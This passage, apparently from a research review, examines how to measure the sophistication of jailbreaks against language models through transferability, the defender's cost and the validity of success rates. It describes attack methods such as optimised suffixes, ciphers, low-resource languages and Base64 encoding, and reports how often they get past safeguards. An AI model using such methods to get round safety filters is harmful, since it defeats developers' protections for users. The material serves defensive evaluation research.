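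Timm and colleagues found that expert-built jailbreaks covered more domains than random ones, which is some evidence that universality reflects skill. But universality can also arise by accident. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found machine-optimised suffixes that failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others.

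*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that most successful attacks in one large public competition were closely tailored to a single task and model, but a significant subset worked on several tasks and models with minimal changes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition in which a group of 63 nearly identical submissions worked on 21 of 41 tasks and across nine models. The paper notes that participants may have arrived at similar templates because they already knew the same techniques. If so, many people could have written the broadest attack in the contest.

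### Attack strength and model similarity

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which make 380 pairs of source and target. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength on the source model is its mean score over the ten responses. The prompt succeeds on the target model if at least one of the ten responses there scores 0.5 or higher.

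The researchers measured the similarity of two models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found its 100 nearest neighbours in each model, which are the other prompts that the model represents most similarly in its internal calculations. They then divided the number of neighbours the two models share by the number that appear in either list. If the models share 50 neighbours per prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

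Strength on the source model predicted success on the target better when the two models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary for transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This first experiment used a fixed set of jailbreaks, most of them not tuned for the source model, so it shows that similar models share weaknesses but is weaker evidence about attacks optimised for one model. Angell and colleagues also averaged transfer in the two directions between each pair of models, which hides any difference between them. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked better on the less well-protected Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Similarity between the models can't explain this difference,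 because it is the same in both directions.

Angell and colleagues then changed the similarity of three pairs by training the source model to imitate the target's answers to harmless requests. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per prompt to 59. Suffixes optimised on the retrained source transferred better than those optimised on the original. The researchers kept the search method and the target the same, so the transfer rate rose without the attack becoming more ingenious. Three pairs are few, but the experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the source model directly.

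### Family resemblance

Models descended from the same pretrained model are especially likely to share weaknesses. *One Leak Away* used a pretrained model's internal representations to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version that the predictor had never seen. The predictions were correct about 75% of the time or more.

Sharing only the training data matters much less, according to Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 small models, three pretrained separately on each of 25 datasets. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, and measured how often each of the resulting 150 models failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

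| What two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates | Best template stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | – |

The last column covers 91 attack templates. When a model is pretrained again on the same data, the most effective template usually changes. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed about a quarter of the time on a model from another run. A ranking of attacks by their success on one target is therefore partly due to chance.

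The most effective attacks were still fairly general. The 10% of prompts that worked most often on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run on the same data. These models have at most a billion parameters. The judge also missed many refusals, but the difference between pretraining runs still appeared when people labelled a sample of the responses.

### Why tuned attacks often fail to carry over

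Ball and colleagues looked for features of optimised suffixes that predict transfer. For each of four models, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99. Most of their analysis therefore concerns universality, or transfer across requests, with a smaller test of transfer between two models.

The best predictor of transfer was how far a suffix pushed the model away from its refusal direction, which is the model's average internal activity on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. A push one standard deviation stronger than average multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained at most 5% of the variation in success. When the researchers made the search program favor suffixes with a stronger push, the success rate on one model rose from 1.4%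 to 2.1%, so the push probably contributes to success.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* that attacks tuned on one model fail on others because they overfit to details of the first. The researchers removed parts of a prompt in turn to measure how much each affected the model's reading of the user's intent. In one example, an optimised suffix accounted for 63% of the total effect on Llama 2 7B but only 35% on Llama 2 13B, which paid more attention to the harmful words. Swapping the two halves of the suffix reduced its share on the 7B model to 40%. An attack based on a general idea should survive such a small change, so this result supports the view that transfer distinguishes such attacks from those that rely on accidental details of one model.

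Failure to transfer may also reflect protections outside the model. *JailBound* (2026) tuned attacks on Qwen2.5-14B and found substantial transfer to several open models, but only 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It lists filters around the commercial system among the possible explanations, along with differences in size and training. An attack could exploit a weakness that both models share and still fail because a filter blocks it.

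### How the choice of targets changes the score

Lin and colleagues' results show how much a transfer score depends on the models tested. Their suffixes, all made on Llama 2 7B, had the following success rates.

| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% |
| o1-preview | 43.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.1% |

The average is 43.7%, but testing only the two Llama models would have given 1.6%, and testing only Vicuna and Mistral would have given 94%. The judge checked for stock refusal phrases, so the high figures probably count some useless answers as successes. The low figures show that prompts can still fail on a closely related model.

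Crude attacks can also score well on transfer. An undisguised request "transfers" to every model without safety training. A simple role-play might work on dozens of poorly protected models, while an intricate attack designed to evade one company's monitoring might work nowhere else. Its extra steps would serve no purpose on a system without that monitoring, and a less capable model might not understand them. In Xu and colleagues' tests, an attack using ciphers succeeded 29% of the time on the four source models but 3.7% of the time on the targets, which had between 3 and 27 billion parameters. Some of the targets may not have been able to read the ciphers.

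Transfer also doesn't closely follow search effort. Xu and colleagues' most token-intensive attack used about 444,000 tokens per request and had the highest transfer rate, at 43%. But an attack that rewrites requests as persuasive arguments reached 36% with about 14,000 tokens. Across all 13 attacks, the rank correlation between token use and transfer rate is about 0.42, which could easily be chance with so few attacks.

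### A fixed panel and a correction for similarity

Defenders of transfer can reply that these problems come from how researchers choose targets. If everyone used the same varied panel of models, nobody could raise a score by picking easy targets or models closely related to the source.

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) offers a way to choose such a panel. The researchers sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. A clustering program then picked the models that best represented the rest. The researchers optimised defences for these representatives and gave every other model the defence made for its nearest representative. Three representatives were enough to cover the population. A panel for attacks might need more. The method doesn't require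 access to the models' weights, so the panel can include commercial systems.

Helm and colleagues also used a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions together. A version for transfer could treat attacks as pupils and target models as questions, with an added term for similarity:

$$\log\frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}} = a_i - r_m + b\,\text{sim}(s_i, m)$$

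Here $p_{im}$ is the chance that attack $i$ succeeds on target $m$, $r_m$ is the target's resistance, and $\text{sim}(s_i, m)$ is the similarity between the target and the attack's source model. The coefficient $b$, estimated from the data, measures how much similarity helps the attack. The attack's corrected score is $a_i$.

Suppose two attacks each succeed half the time on a target with $r_m = 0$, and $b$ is 4. The first attack's source has a similarity of 0.5 to the target, so the attack's corrected score is −2. The second attack's source has a similarity of 0.1, so that attack's corrected score is −0.4. On an equally resistant model with a similarity of 0.1 to both sources, the first attack should succeed about 17% of the time and the second 50%.

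Including the plain request as one of the attacks would show how much each disguise adds. Researchers should measure the similarity between models on harmless prompts, as Angell and colleagues did. If they measured it by which jailbreaks work on both models, they would remove the effect they wanted to study.

The correction is hard to apply to hand-written attacks, which often have no clear source model. Similarity may also help optimised suffixes more than role-play, in which case one value of $b$ would not suit both. A panel with fixed weights allows comparisons over time, but it will gradually stop resembling the systems that people use. An ingenious attack that works on only one system will score low under any adjustment, because the score is meant to measure breadth.

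### Which difficulty transfer measures

Transfer most directly affects difficulty of use, and a high score means the attack is easier to use. If a known jailbreak transfers well, someone can paste it into another model without adapting it. Trajectory Labs, by contrast, spent days adapting its attack when the safeguards changed. Attackers can also save money by searching on a cheap or open model and using the result elsewhere.

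Transfer is weak evidence of how hard a prompt was to invent. A prompt that works on many unrelated, well-protected models without tuning is unlikely to be an accident, but someone may have copied it or thought of it in minutes. A prompt that fails to transfer may still have taken an expert weeks to develop.

Transfer is also a weak indicator of how hard an attack is to defend against. A weakness shared by many models may be harder to remove by training than a weakness in one model, and every developer has to deal with it. But an attack can transfer widely and still be easy to block, as when a perplexity filter catches adversarial suffixes. Cai and colleagues even use transfer as a defence, by running each prompt on a small model first and checking whether its answers are harmful. This check is more likely to catch an attack that works on many models.

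## The defender's cost of stopping an attack

A developer who learns of a new jailbreak may care more about how hard it will be to stop than about how long it took to find. On this view, the harder an attack is to stop, the more sophisticated it is. A prompt is crude if a one-line filter can block it without blocking legitimate requests, even if it took a month to find. A sophisticated attack uses prompts so similar to ordinary ones that the developer can't block them without also refusing thousands of legitimate requests.

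"Cost to break" can mean either what an attacker spends to break a defended model or what a developer spends to break an attack so that it no longer works. Miah and colleagues base their ratios for rating defences on the attacker's spending, but only the developer's spending measures how hard it is to defend against an attack.

### Adding up the cost

Stopping an attack can cost a developer in four ways:

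- examples of the attack, which the developer needs in order to learn its pattern
- engineering time
- the delay that a new check adds to every answer
- ordinary requests that the new check wrongly refuses, known as over-refusal

The defender's cost of an attack $a$ is the least total cost of any fix $f$ that makes the attack and its close variants rarely succeed:

$$C_{\text{def}}(a) = \min_{f}\,\{\,c_E E + c_H H + c_L L + c_R R\,\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{ASR}(v \mid f) \le \tau \ \text{ for } v = a \text{ and all } v \in V(a)$$

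Here $E$ is the number of examples, $H$ the hours of engineering, $L$ the total delay and $R$ the number of wrongly refused requests over some period, such as a month. Each $c$ is a price. $V(a)$ is a set of variants that the developer did not see while building the fix, and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable success rate. Without the condition on variants, blocking the exact text that someone reported would count as a fix, and every attack would cost almost nothing to stop.

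Suppose two defenses stop an attack. A word filter takes 2 hours to write and wrongly refuses one ordinary request in 1,000, while a trained classifier takes 24 hours and wrongly refuses one in 100,000. An hour of engineering costs $100 and a wrong refusal costs 10 cents. For a service with a million requests a day, the filter costs $3,200 over 30 days and the classifier costs $2,430, so the attack's score is the lower of the two, $2,430. For a service with 10,000 requests a day, the filter costs $230 and is the cheaper defense, so the score is $230. By this measure, the same attack is about ten times as sophisticated against the larger service.

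Nobody can try every possible fix, so in practice the score is an upper limit, set by the cheapest fix that anyone has found.

### One example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports the first experiment of this kind. It tested how well a developer could block six attack strategies after seeing only a few successful examples of each. It also tested the defence against an unseen variant of each strategy.

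| Strategy | Unseen variant |
|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model | Adds misspellings and translated words |
| Request hidden in a coding or table-filling task | Hidden in a writing task |
| Instruction to warn instead of refusing | Adds a second instruction |
| Many examples of a model complying | More examples |
| Gradual multi-turn conversation | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | A different cipher |

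The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind a filter that checked incoming prompts. For each attack strategy, a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the known examples, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers trained the filter on these imitations and on ordinary prompts. With one real example of each strategy, this training reduced the attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 240 on strategies the filter had seen and more than 15 on unseen variants.

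Adding the full set of imitations cut the average success rate across seen and unseen attacks from 12% to about 1.3%. A developer can therefore use computation to make up for a shortage of examples. A defence that needed less computation, which searched prompts for telltale patterns of characters, also did well on the strategies it had seen, but its effectiveness fell much more on the variants.

The trained filter only slightly increased refusals of ordinary requests. But its ordinary training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped. They also trained the filter on all the strategies together, so the experiment does not show how hard each one is to stop. To compare the strategies, one would have to train a separate filter on each and count the examples it needed to reach the same success rate.

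The burden on the defender also depends on how much harm each example of the attack does. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate if a single harmful answer can cause substantial damage, because the developer may learn of the attack only after someone has used it.

### Later measurements

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) came closer to a separate measure of the effort needed to stop each attack. They updated a small filter with one new prompt at a time and counted the updates it needed to reach its best detection rate on 50 held-out prompts. The ten attacks took between 2 and 38 updates, with a median of 2. Two template attacks took 2 updates each. Requests in Zulu or in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, took more updates, and detection often levelled off at a lower rate. A version of Llama Guard, a larger filter, needed between 4 and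 44 updates for the same attacks.

These counts only approximate the cost in the formula, because the best detection rate differed between attacks. A filter that levels off at 90% after ten updates gets the same count as one that reaches 100% after ten, even though it detects fewer prompts. The held-out prompts also came from the same attack methods as the training prompts, so the filters were not tested on unseen variants.

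The most complete figures come from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the security company Sangfor updates its commercial filter when a new threat gets past it. Staff spend about 2 hours confirming the threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Software then generates about 4,000 training samples and retrains the filter. The process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs an extra stage of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a less common language, which then went to human staff.

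The updated filter also did well on published attacks that used similar techniques but were not in its training data, which suggests that it generalized beyond Sangfor's own examples. However, the automated process takes nearly the same time for every threat, so that time is a poor measure of how hard an attack is to stop. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which describes another self-updating filter, gives even less basis for comparison. It reports that the filter detected an average of 93.1% of attacks from their prompts across more than ten attack families.

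The defender's cost has to include over-refusal, because a filter can catch nearly all attacks while blocking many harmless prompts. Sangfor's original filter caught 97% of role-play attacks but also blocked 67% of harmless role-play. After an update, it caught 98% of the attacks and blocked less than 2% of the harmless prompts.

### Filters and probes

The cost of stopping an attack also depends on where the developer tries to stop it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on two older open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B. Some examine only the prompt. These include a perplexity filter and a guard model, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful text. Others are probes, simple classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity.

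The researchers used 100 harmful requests in three forms: plain, with a machine-optimised suffix, and inside fluent text that a search program had adapted to each safeguard. The table gives the share of prompts blocked.

| Safeguard | Protected model | Fluent | Suffix | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Either | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model | Either | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Middle-layer probe | Vicuna | 0% | 22% | 89% |
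| Middle-layer probe | Llama 2 | 49% | 93% | 94% |
| Early-layer probe | Vicuna | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 44% |

The block rates of the prompt filters depended only on the class of attack, because these filters do not use the protected model. A developer could therefore measure a filter's block rate once for each class of attack and use the result for several models. The probes' block rates also depended on the model, so a developer would have to measure them again for each model.

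A safeguard can have a high block rate but provide little protection. The middle-layer probe blocked about half of the fluent prompts on Llama 2, but in those cases the search had found no prompt that could pass the probe. With no safeguard, the attack had succeeded on only one of those requests.

The guard model was the only safeguard that greatly reduced the success of the fluent attack on Vicuna, from 74% to 3%. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed replaced the search program with a language model that rewrote the request, 19% of attempts succeeded despite the guard. The rewriting attack was therefore harder for the guard to stop, even though it tried a median of only 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the search program.

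### Over-refusal and existing defences

Safeguards can cause more over-refusal together than their separate results suggest. Without safeguards, Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. With seven safeguards tested one at a time, it refused 60 of the prompts under at least one safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven together, the system refused 83, including 23 that it had answered under each safeguard separately. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, it refused 398. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which can affect how the model and the other safeguards respond.

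This supports the serious objection that the defender's cost depends on the defences already in place. A new filter might cause a few refusals on an unprotected model and many more on a system that already has six safeguards. As with the attacker's cost, testing every attack on the same reference system would reduce this problem, as long as both the model and its safeguards stayed fixed.

The main cost to the defender also depends on the defence. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven defences on six open models. The most effective one makes the model examine each request before answering. It let through at most 8.5% of plain harmful requests, but with one model it refused more than half of a set of harmless prompts that contained sensitive words. A defence that runs several altered copies of each prompt used the most computation. The harmful requests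 were undisguised, so these results are better evidence of the defences' side effects than of their strength against jailbreaks.

### Carrying a fix to another model

If a fix works on many models, developers can share the work of developing it. Helm and colleagues tested this with a simple defence that places one example of an attack and a refusal before every prompt. They chose the best example for each of 23 models and tried it on other models. A fix for one model helped another more when the two behaved similarly. Using the fix from the most similar model worked better than using one from a model made by the same company. Fixes for just three representative models gave 93% to 99% of the benefit of using fixes for all 23, depending on the judge.

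However, the defence also made models refuse more harmless requests. Among the models the researchers had optimised it for, compliance with harmless requests fell from 73% to 41% according to one judge and from 68% to 47% according to another. On new attacks, the increase in wrongly refused requests roughly matched the fall in successful attacks. The low cost of development would therefore make little difference to a total cost that included over-refusal.

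A defence that makes one model safer can make another less safe. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, one defence based on added instructions reduced the share of harmful requests accepted by a DeepSeek model from 18.1% to 7.5%, but raised the share accepted by Llama 3.1 8B from 7.5% to 25.6%.

### Patches that miss the idea

An easy patch may stop the reported prompt but not other prompts based on the same idea. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes this difference using "patch regions", which are families of attacks that a single repair can stop. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely attacks in ten families of 100, and testers find them at random. If each repair stops only one attack, testers need about 7,500 finds on average, including repeats, before every attack has a repair. If each repair stops a whole family, they need about 29.

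*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) tests patches for both missed variants and over-refusal. For each harmful prompt that a model had answered, it generates 19 variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless prompts, half with the same structure as the original and half with the same sensitive words. The paper tests four methods that alter a model's internal activity to make it refuse. Some patches that stopped most of the harmful variants also made the model refuse many of the harmless prompts, even though its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

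Canesse and colleagues report the two results separately, so they don't have to decide how much weight to give a wrong refusal. But their variants mostly change the wording of a request, so a patch could stop all 19 and still fail when an attacker uses the same idea in a new story. The defender's cost therefore depends heavily on who chooses the variants and how far they differ from the original.

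A fix may also target the look of a jailbreak instead of its purpose. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that three of eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. This may be because these systems refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless. Putting harmless requests in the same disguises would test this. The benchmark's organisers keep their attacks private, partly so that developers can't tune systems to them.

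Tests with a fixed set of attacks also tend to overstate how well a fix works, because real attackers adapt to it.

### Easy to invent, expensive to stop

Even a perfect measure of the defender's cost would not show how hard an attack was to invent. Translating a request into Zulu takes seconds with a translation tool and encoding it in Base64 takes no skill, yet these were among the attacks that Yang and colleagues' filter learned most slowly. A nonsensical machine-optimised suffix takes much more computation to find but is easy to filter out.

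Attacks that use an unusual language or code are hard to stop partly because the defender's tools handle them poorly. Ming and colleagues blame their system's two failures on the models that generate its training data, which are weak in less common languages. Peng and colleagues had a similar problem when their model's imitation of a cipher attack came out as a muddled request that no longer matched the intended one. As such models improve, stopping these attacks should take less effort, although inventing them will be no easier than before.

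## The case against a single score

The objection to a single score is that any number is premature until its author has defined exactly what it measures. Someone who wants one could try to combine the measures, since ranking attacks by the effort they require of the defender can produce quite a different order from the other measures.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft raise this objection to attack success rates in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They do not discuss measuring sophistication, and they call some jailbreaks "sophisticated" without defining the word. But their argument should apply even more strongly to sophistication, because a success rate looks much easier to define.

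### From a concept to a score

Researchers who use success rates to call one jailbreak more effective than another have to assume that the result will hold beyond the cases tested and that success rate is what "effective" means. Doctors would make the same two assumptions if they called a new drug better because 65% of patients on it were alive after three years, compared with 40% on the old one. They would be assuming that the result will hold for other patients and that three-year survival is what "better" means, even though it leaves out side effects and price.

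Chouldechova and colleagues describe measurement as a series of steps. Researchers start with a background concept such as "safety", which people understand in many ways. They define it precisely, turn the definition into an instrument, and run the instrument to get a score. For jailbreaks, the instrument is a set of requests and a judge. Jailbreak researchers often skip the definition step. The definition also has to fit the concept. Defining unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" would be precise but useless, because the word has nothing to do with safety.

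For the missing step, they propose a probabilistic threat model:

$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$$

Here $s$ is the true criterion of success, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of harmful requests that the researchers care about, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information. An experiment's judge and list of requests only approximate $s$ and $\mathcal{D}$, sometimes badly. One published set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. It also includes ten requests about political activities, only one of which would clearly break OpenAI's rules if answered. A model that answers such questions looks vulnerable even if its answers are acceptable.

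Two success rates are comparable if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a good estimate of its quantity (measurement validity).

### Two success rates, two questions

The earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a request with a 5% chance of success per try about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries.

Researchers use "attack success rate" both for how often a prompt succeeds in a single attempt and for how often it succeeds at least once in repeated attempts, so two reported rates may not be comparable. A prompt that succeeds in 5% of single attempts would succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time.

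Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of this kind in a well-known paper. The paper reported a success rate of 89% for a method that varies the model's decoding settings, which control how it chooses each token, and 31% for a suffix search. But the first method could pick the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the suffix search had only one response per request.

They then ran their own experiment to test whether the decoding settings mattered. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models, collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings, and later added two higher temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. On the 13-billion-parameter model, about 20% of individual responses succeeded under almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

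These results are compatible because an average doesn't show how success is spread across requests. Suppose 5 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 95 never do. The average success rate per try is 5%, and after 50 tries only those 5 requests have succeeded. If every request instead succeeds 5% of the time, the average per try is the same, but about 92 requests succeed at least once in 50 tries. Raising the temperature moved the model towards the second pattern. Many requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, while others worked less often.

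Repetition alone can therefore rival an elaborate attack. When the researchers sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B undisguised, 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, a high success rate is weak evidence of ingenuity unless the attack also outperforms plain repetition.

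The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded 64% of the time with five separate searches, while one built on nested fiction succeeded 32% of the time with one try. When the rewriting attack was cut to one search and the fiction attack was given five tries, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the fiction attack's rose to 66%.

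### When the judge is wrong

Even if two rates answer the same question, errors by the judge can make them misleading. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate for single attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first model, the measured rate is 60%. With 0.76 and 0.16 on the second, it is 46%. The first model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

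*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that human reviewers agreed with one automatic judge on only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses it had flagged as harmful, or 22%. The reviewers used a fairly broad definition of harmful, counting any response in which the model partly complied, even if its information was wrong. Four other judges did little better than guessing on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

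The same study corrected success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. In one comparison, this moved an attack that tries many random respellings of a request from first place to last. The correction may be too harsh on attacks with several flagged responses per request. If each of five flagged responses independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 71% chance that at least one is.

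Other evidence is more favourable to judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best agreed with the labels 92% of the time on one set and 95% on the other.

The rarity of real successes helps reconcile the two findings. On one of the sets, Mu's best judge wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attacks. Suppose it checks 10,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful, and correctly flags 90 of those. At that error rate, it will also flag about 386 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 19% of the flagged responses will be harmful. A judge can therefore agree closely with people on a balanced test and still be wrong about most of the successes it reports.

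Repeated attempts make the problem worse. With the same error rate and independent errors, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have an 86% chance of a false success within 50 tries. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) warn that false positives inflate the success rates of attacks that use many attempts, and recommend that researchers check such results by hand. They also compared two widely used judges on more than five million responses and found biases of up to 25% for specific attacks.

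Published rates can also be too low, because judges can miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested three general chat models as judges against human labels and found that they recognised between 6% and 65% of real successes. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), only 14% of the responses that one judge counted as successes were harmful, compared with 79% for another. But the first judge caught 85% of the harmful responses that at least one of them had flagged, while the second caught only 30%.

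### Answers that would not work

A model can also comply with a harmful request but give an answer that is useless in practice. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) built a judge that checks each step of an answer against web sources, then checks whether the steps are in a workable order. They applied it to multi-step answers that four benchmarks had counted as successful jailbreaks.

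| Benchmark | Counted successes | Judged invalid |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 34.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 51.0% |

Overall, the new judge rejected 58 of the 245 answers, or about 24%. These samples are small, and nobody independently checked the rejected answers. The judge also wrongly accepted 42% of 154 answers in which models deliberately gave false information, although the five other judging methods accepted more, between 57% and 96%.

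Wu and colleagues do not claim that success must mean working instructions. For some requests, such as those for biological weapons, any attempt to help may count as a failure of the model, even if the answer is wrong. A developer testing whether its refusals hold and a government estimating how much an attacker gains could reasonably score the same response differently. Better judges can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how to define $s$.

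### A review of 445 benchmarks

Poor definitions are common throughout AI evaluation. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

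Just 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. This omission matters for jailbreaks because test sets are often small. Beyer and colleagues calculate that an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%.

When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, the two reviewers agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the review's exact percentages deserve less weight than the general pattern. Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers state a precise definition and measure the parts of a complex concept separately, but they accept that combining several measures can help if no single one is adequate.

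### Which definition, attacker and target?

"Sophistication" is still at the first step, a background concept. Most of the text measures skip the second step, defining the concept, and go straight from the word to an instrument such as a perplexity score. A definition would require choosing a meaning, such as difficulty of invention, and then specifying the rest of the threat model. For example, sophistication could be defined as the median time that an expert with $1,000 of computation and no inside information needs to find a prompt that gets a fixed version of a model to give usable answers to 75% of a fixed set of requests.

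Each part of this definition can change the result. A novice would take longer than an expert, and a new filter on the target could turn an afternoon's work into a week's. If only one request has to succeed, the attacker can stop much sooner. These choices are all valid, but researchers who choose differently are measuring different things, even if they all call the result sophistication. A trend also has to be based on measurements of the same thing. AISI's 40-fold increase doesn't meet this requirement as a measure of invention, because the shorter time was spent applying a public attack.

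A definition can come after measurement, as it did with the thermometer. But thermometers gave similar readings, so people had reason to think they were all tracking the same thing. Measures of sophistication do not agree in this way. Even the twelve text metrics in the study of two million conversations mostly correlated weakly with one another. The thermometer example therefore supports continuing to collect perplexities, costs and hours under their own names, but it gives little support for calling any of them "sophistication".

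### Why people want a number anyway

People who have to act can't always wait for a definition. A developer with forty new jailbreak reports has to decide which to fix first, and a company may have to choose between two models. Without a score, they will probably rely on impressions, so they will still be weighing different considerations against one another, but in a way nobody else can check.

Vague concepts can have useful measures. Chouldechova and colleagues themselves mention gross domestic product, which is used to represent the health of an economy, and the Apgar score for newborn babies. The Apgar score adds up marks for five signs, including pulse and breathing. It gives staff a quick, shared way to describe a baby's condition just after birth, though it doesn't fully define the baby's health.

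The leaderboard from Timm and colleagues has a similarly limited purpose. The minimum standard published with it covers attacks that are easy to find and that some developers already block. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails it lacks protections available elsewhere. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether a universal jailbreak costs $58 or $120. That difference would matter much more if someone used the figures to claim that attackers had become twice as skilled.

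Beyer and colleagues, who want much stricter evaluation, also present the opposing view that research can advance with flawed measures. Image generation improved rapidly even though its standard metrics were biased and sometimes didn't match human perception. But anyone could see that the pictures were getting better. There is no equally simple way to tell whether a jailbreak is sophisticated, so a misleading score could go unnoticed for much longer.

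### A profile or an index

The alternative to a single index is a profile, which reports several scores side by side. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), which covers tests of general AI capability, raises two questions about any total score that also apply to adversarial prompts: whether a point on one component means the same as a point on another, and whether a high score on one component may make up for a low score on another.

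Suppose three attacks receive the following marks out of 10 for difficulty. The marks are invented, but the first two rows fit the pattern described earlier.

| Attack | Invention | Use | Defence | Equal weights | 60% on invention | 60% on defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Rare language | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Long conversation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

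Each attack ranks first under some set of weights, so the weights decide which is the most sophisticated. Converting every component into dollars would put them on the same scale, but it wouldn't justify letting an expensive search make up for an easy defence. An attack that is difficult to use may seem more sophisticated, but it is less dangerous because fewer people can run it. A developer deciding what to fix first would therefore want difficulty in the "use" column to lower the score.

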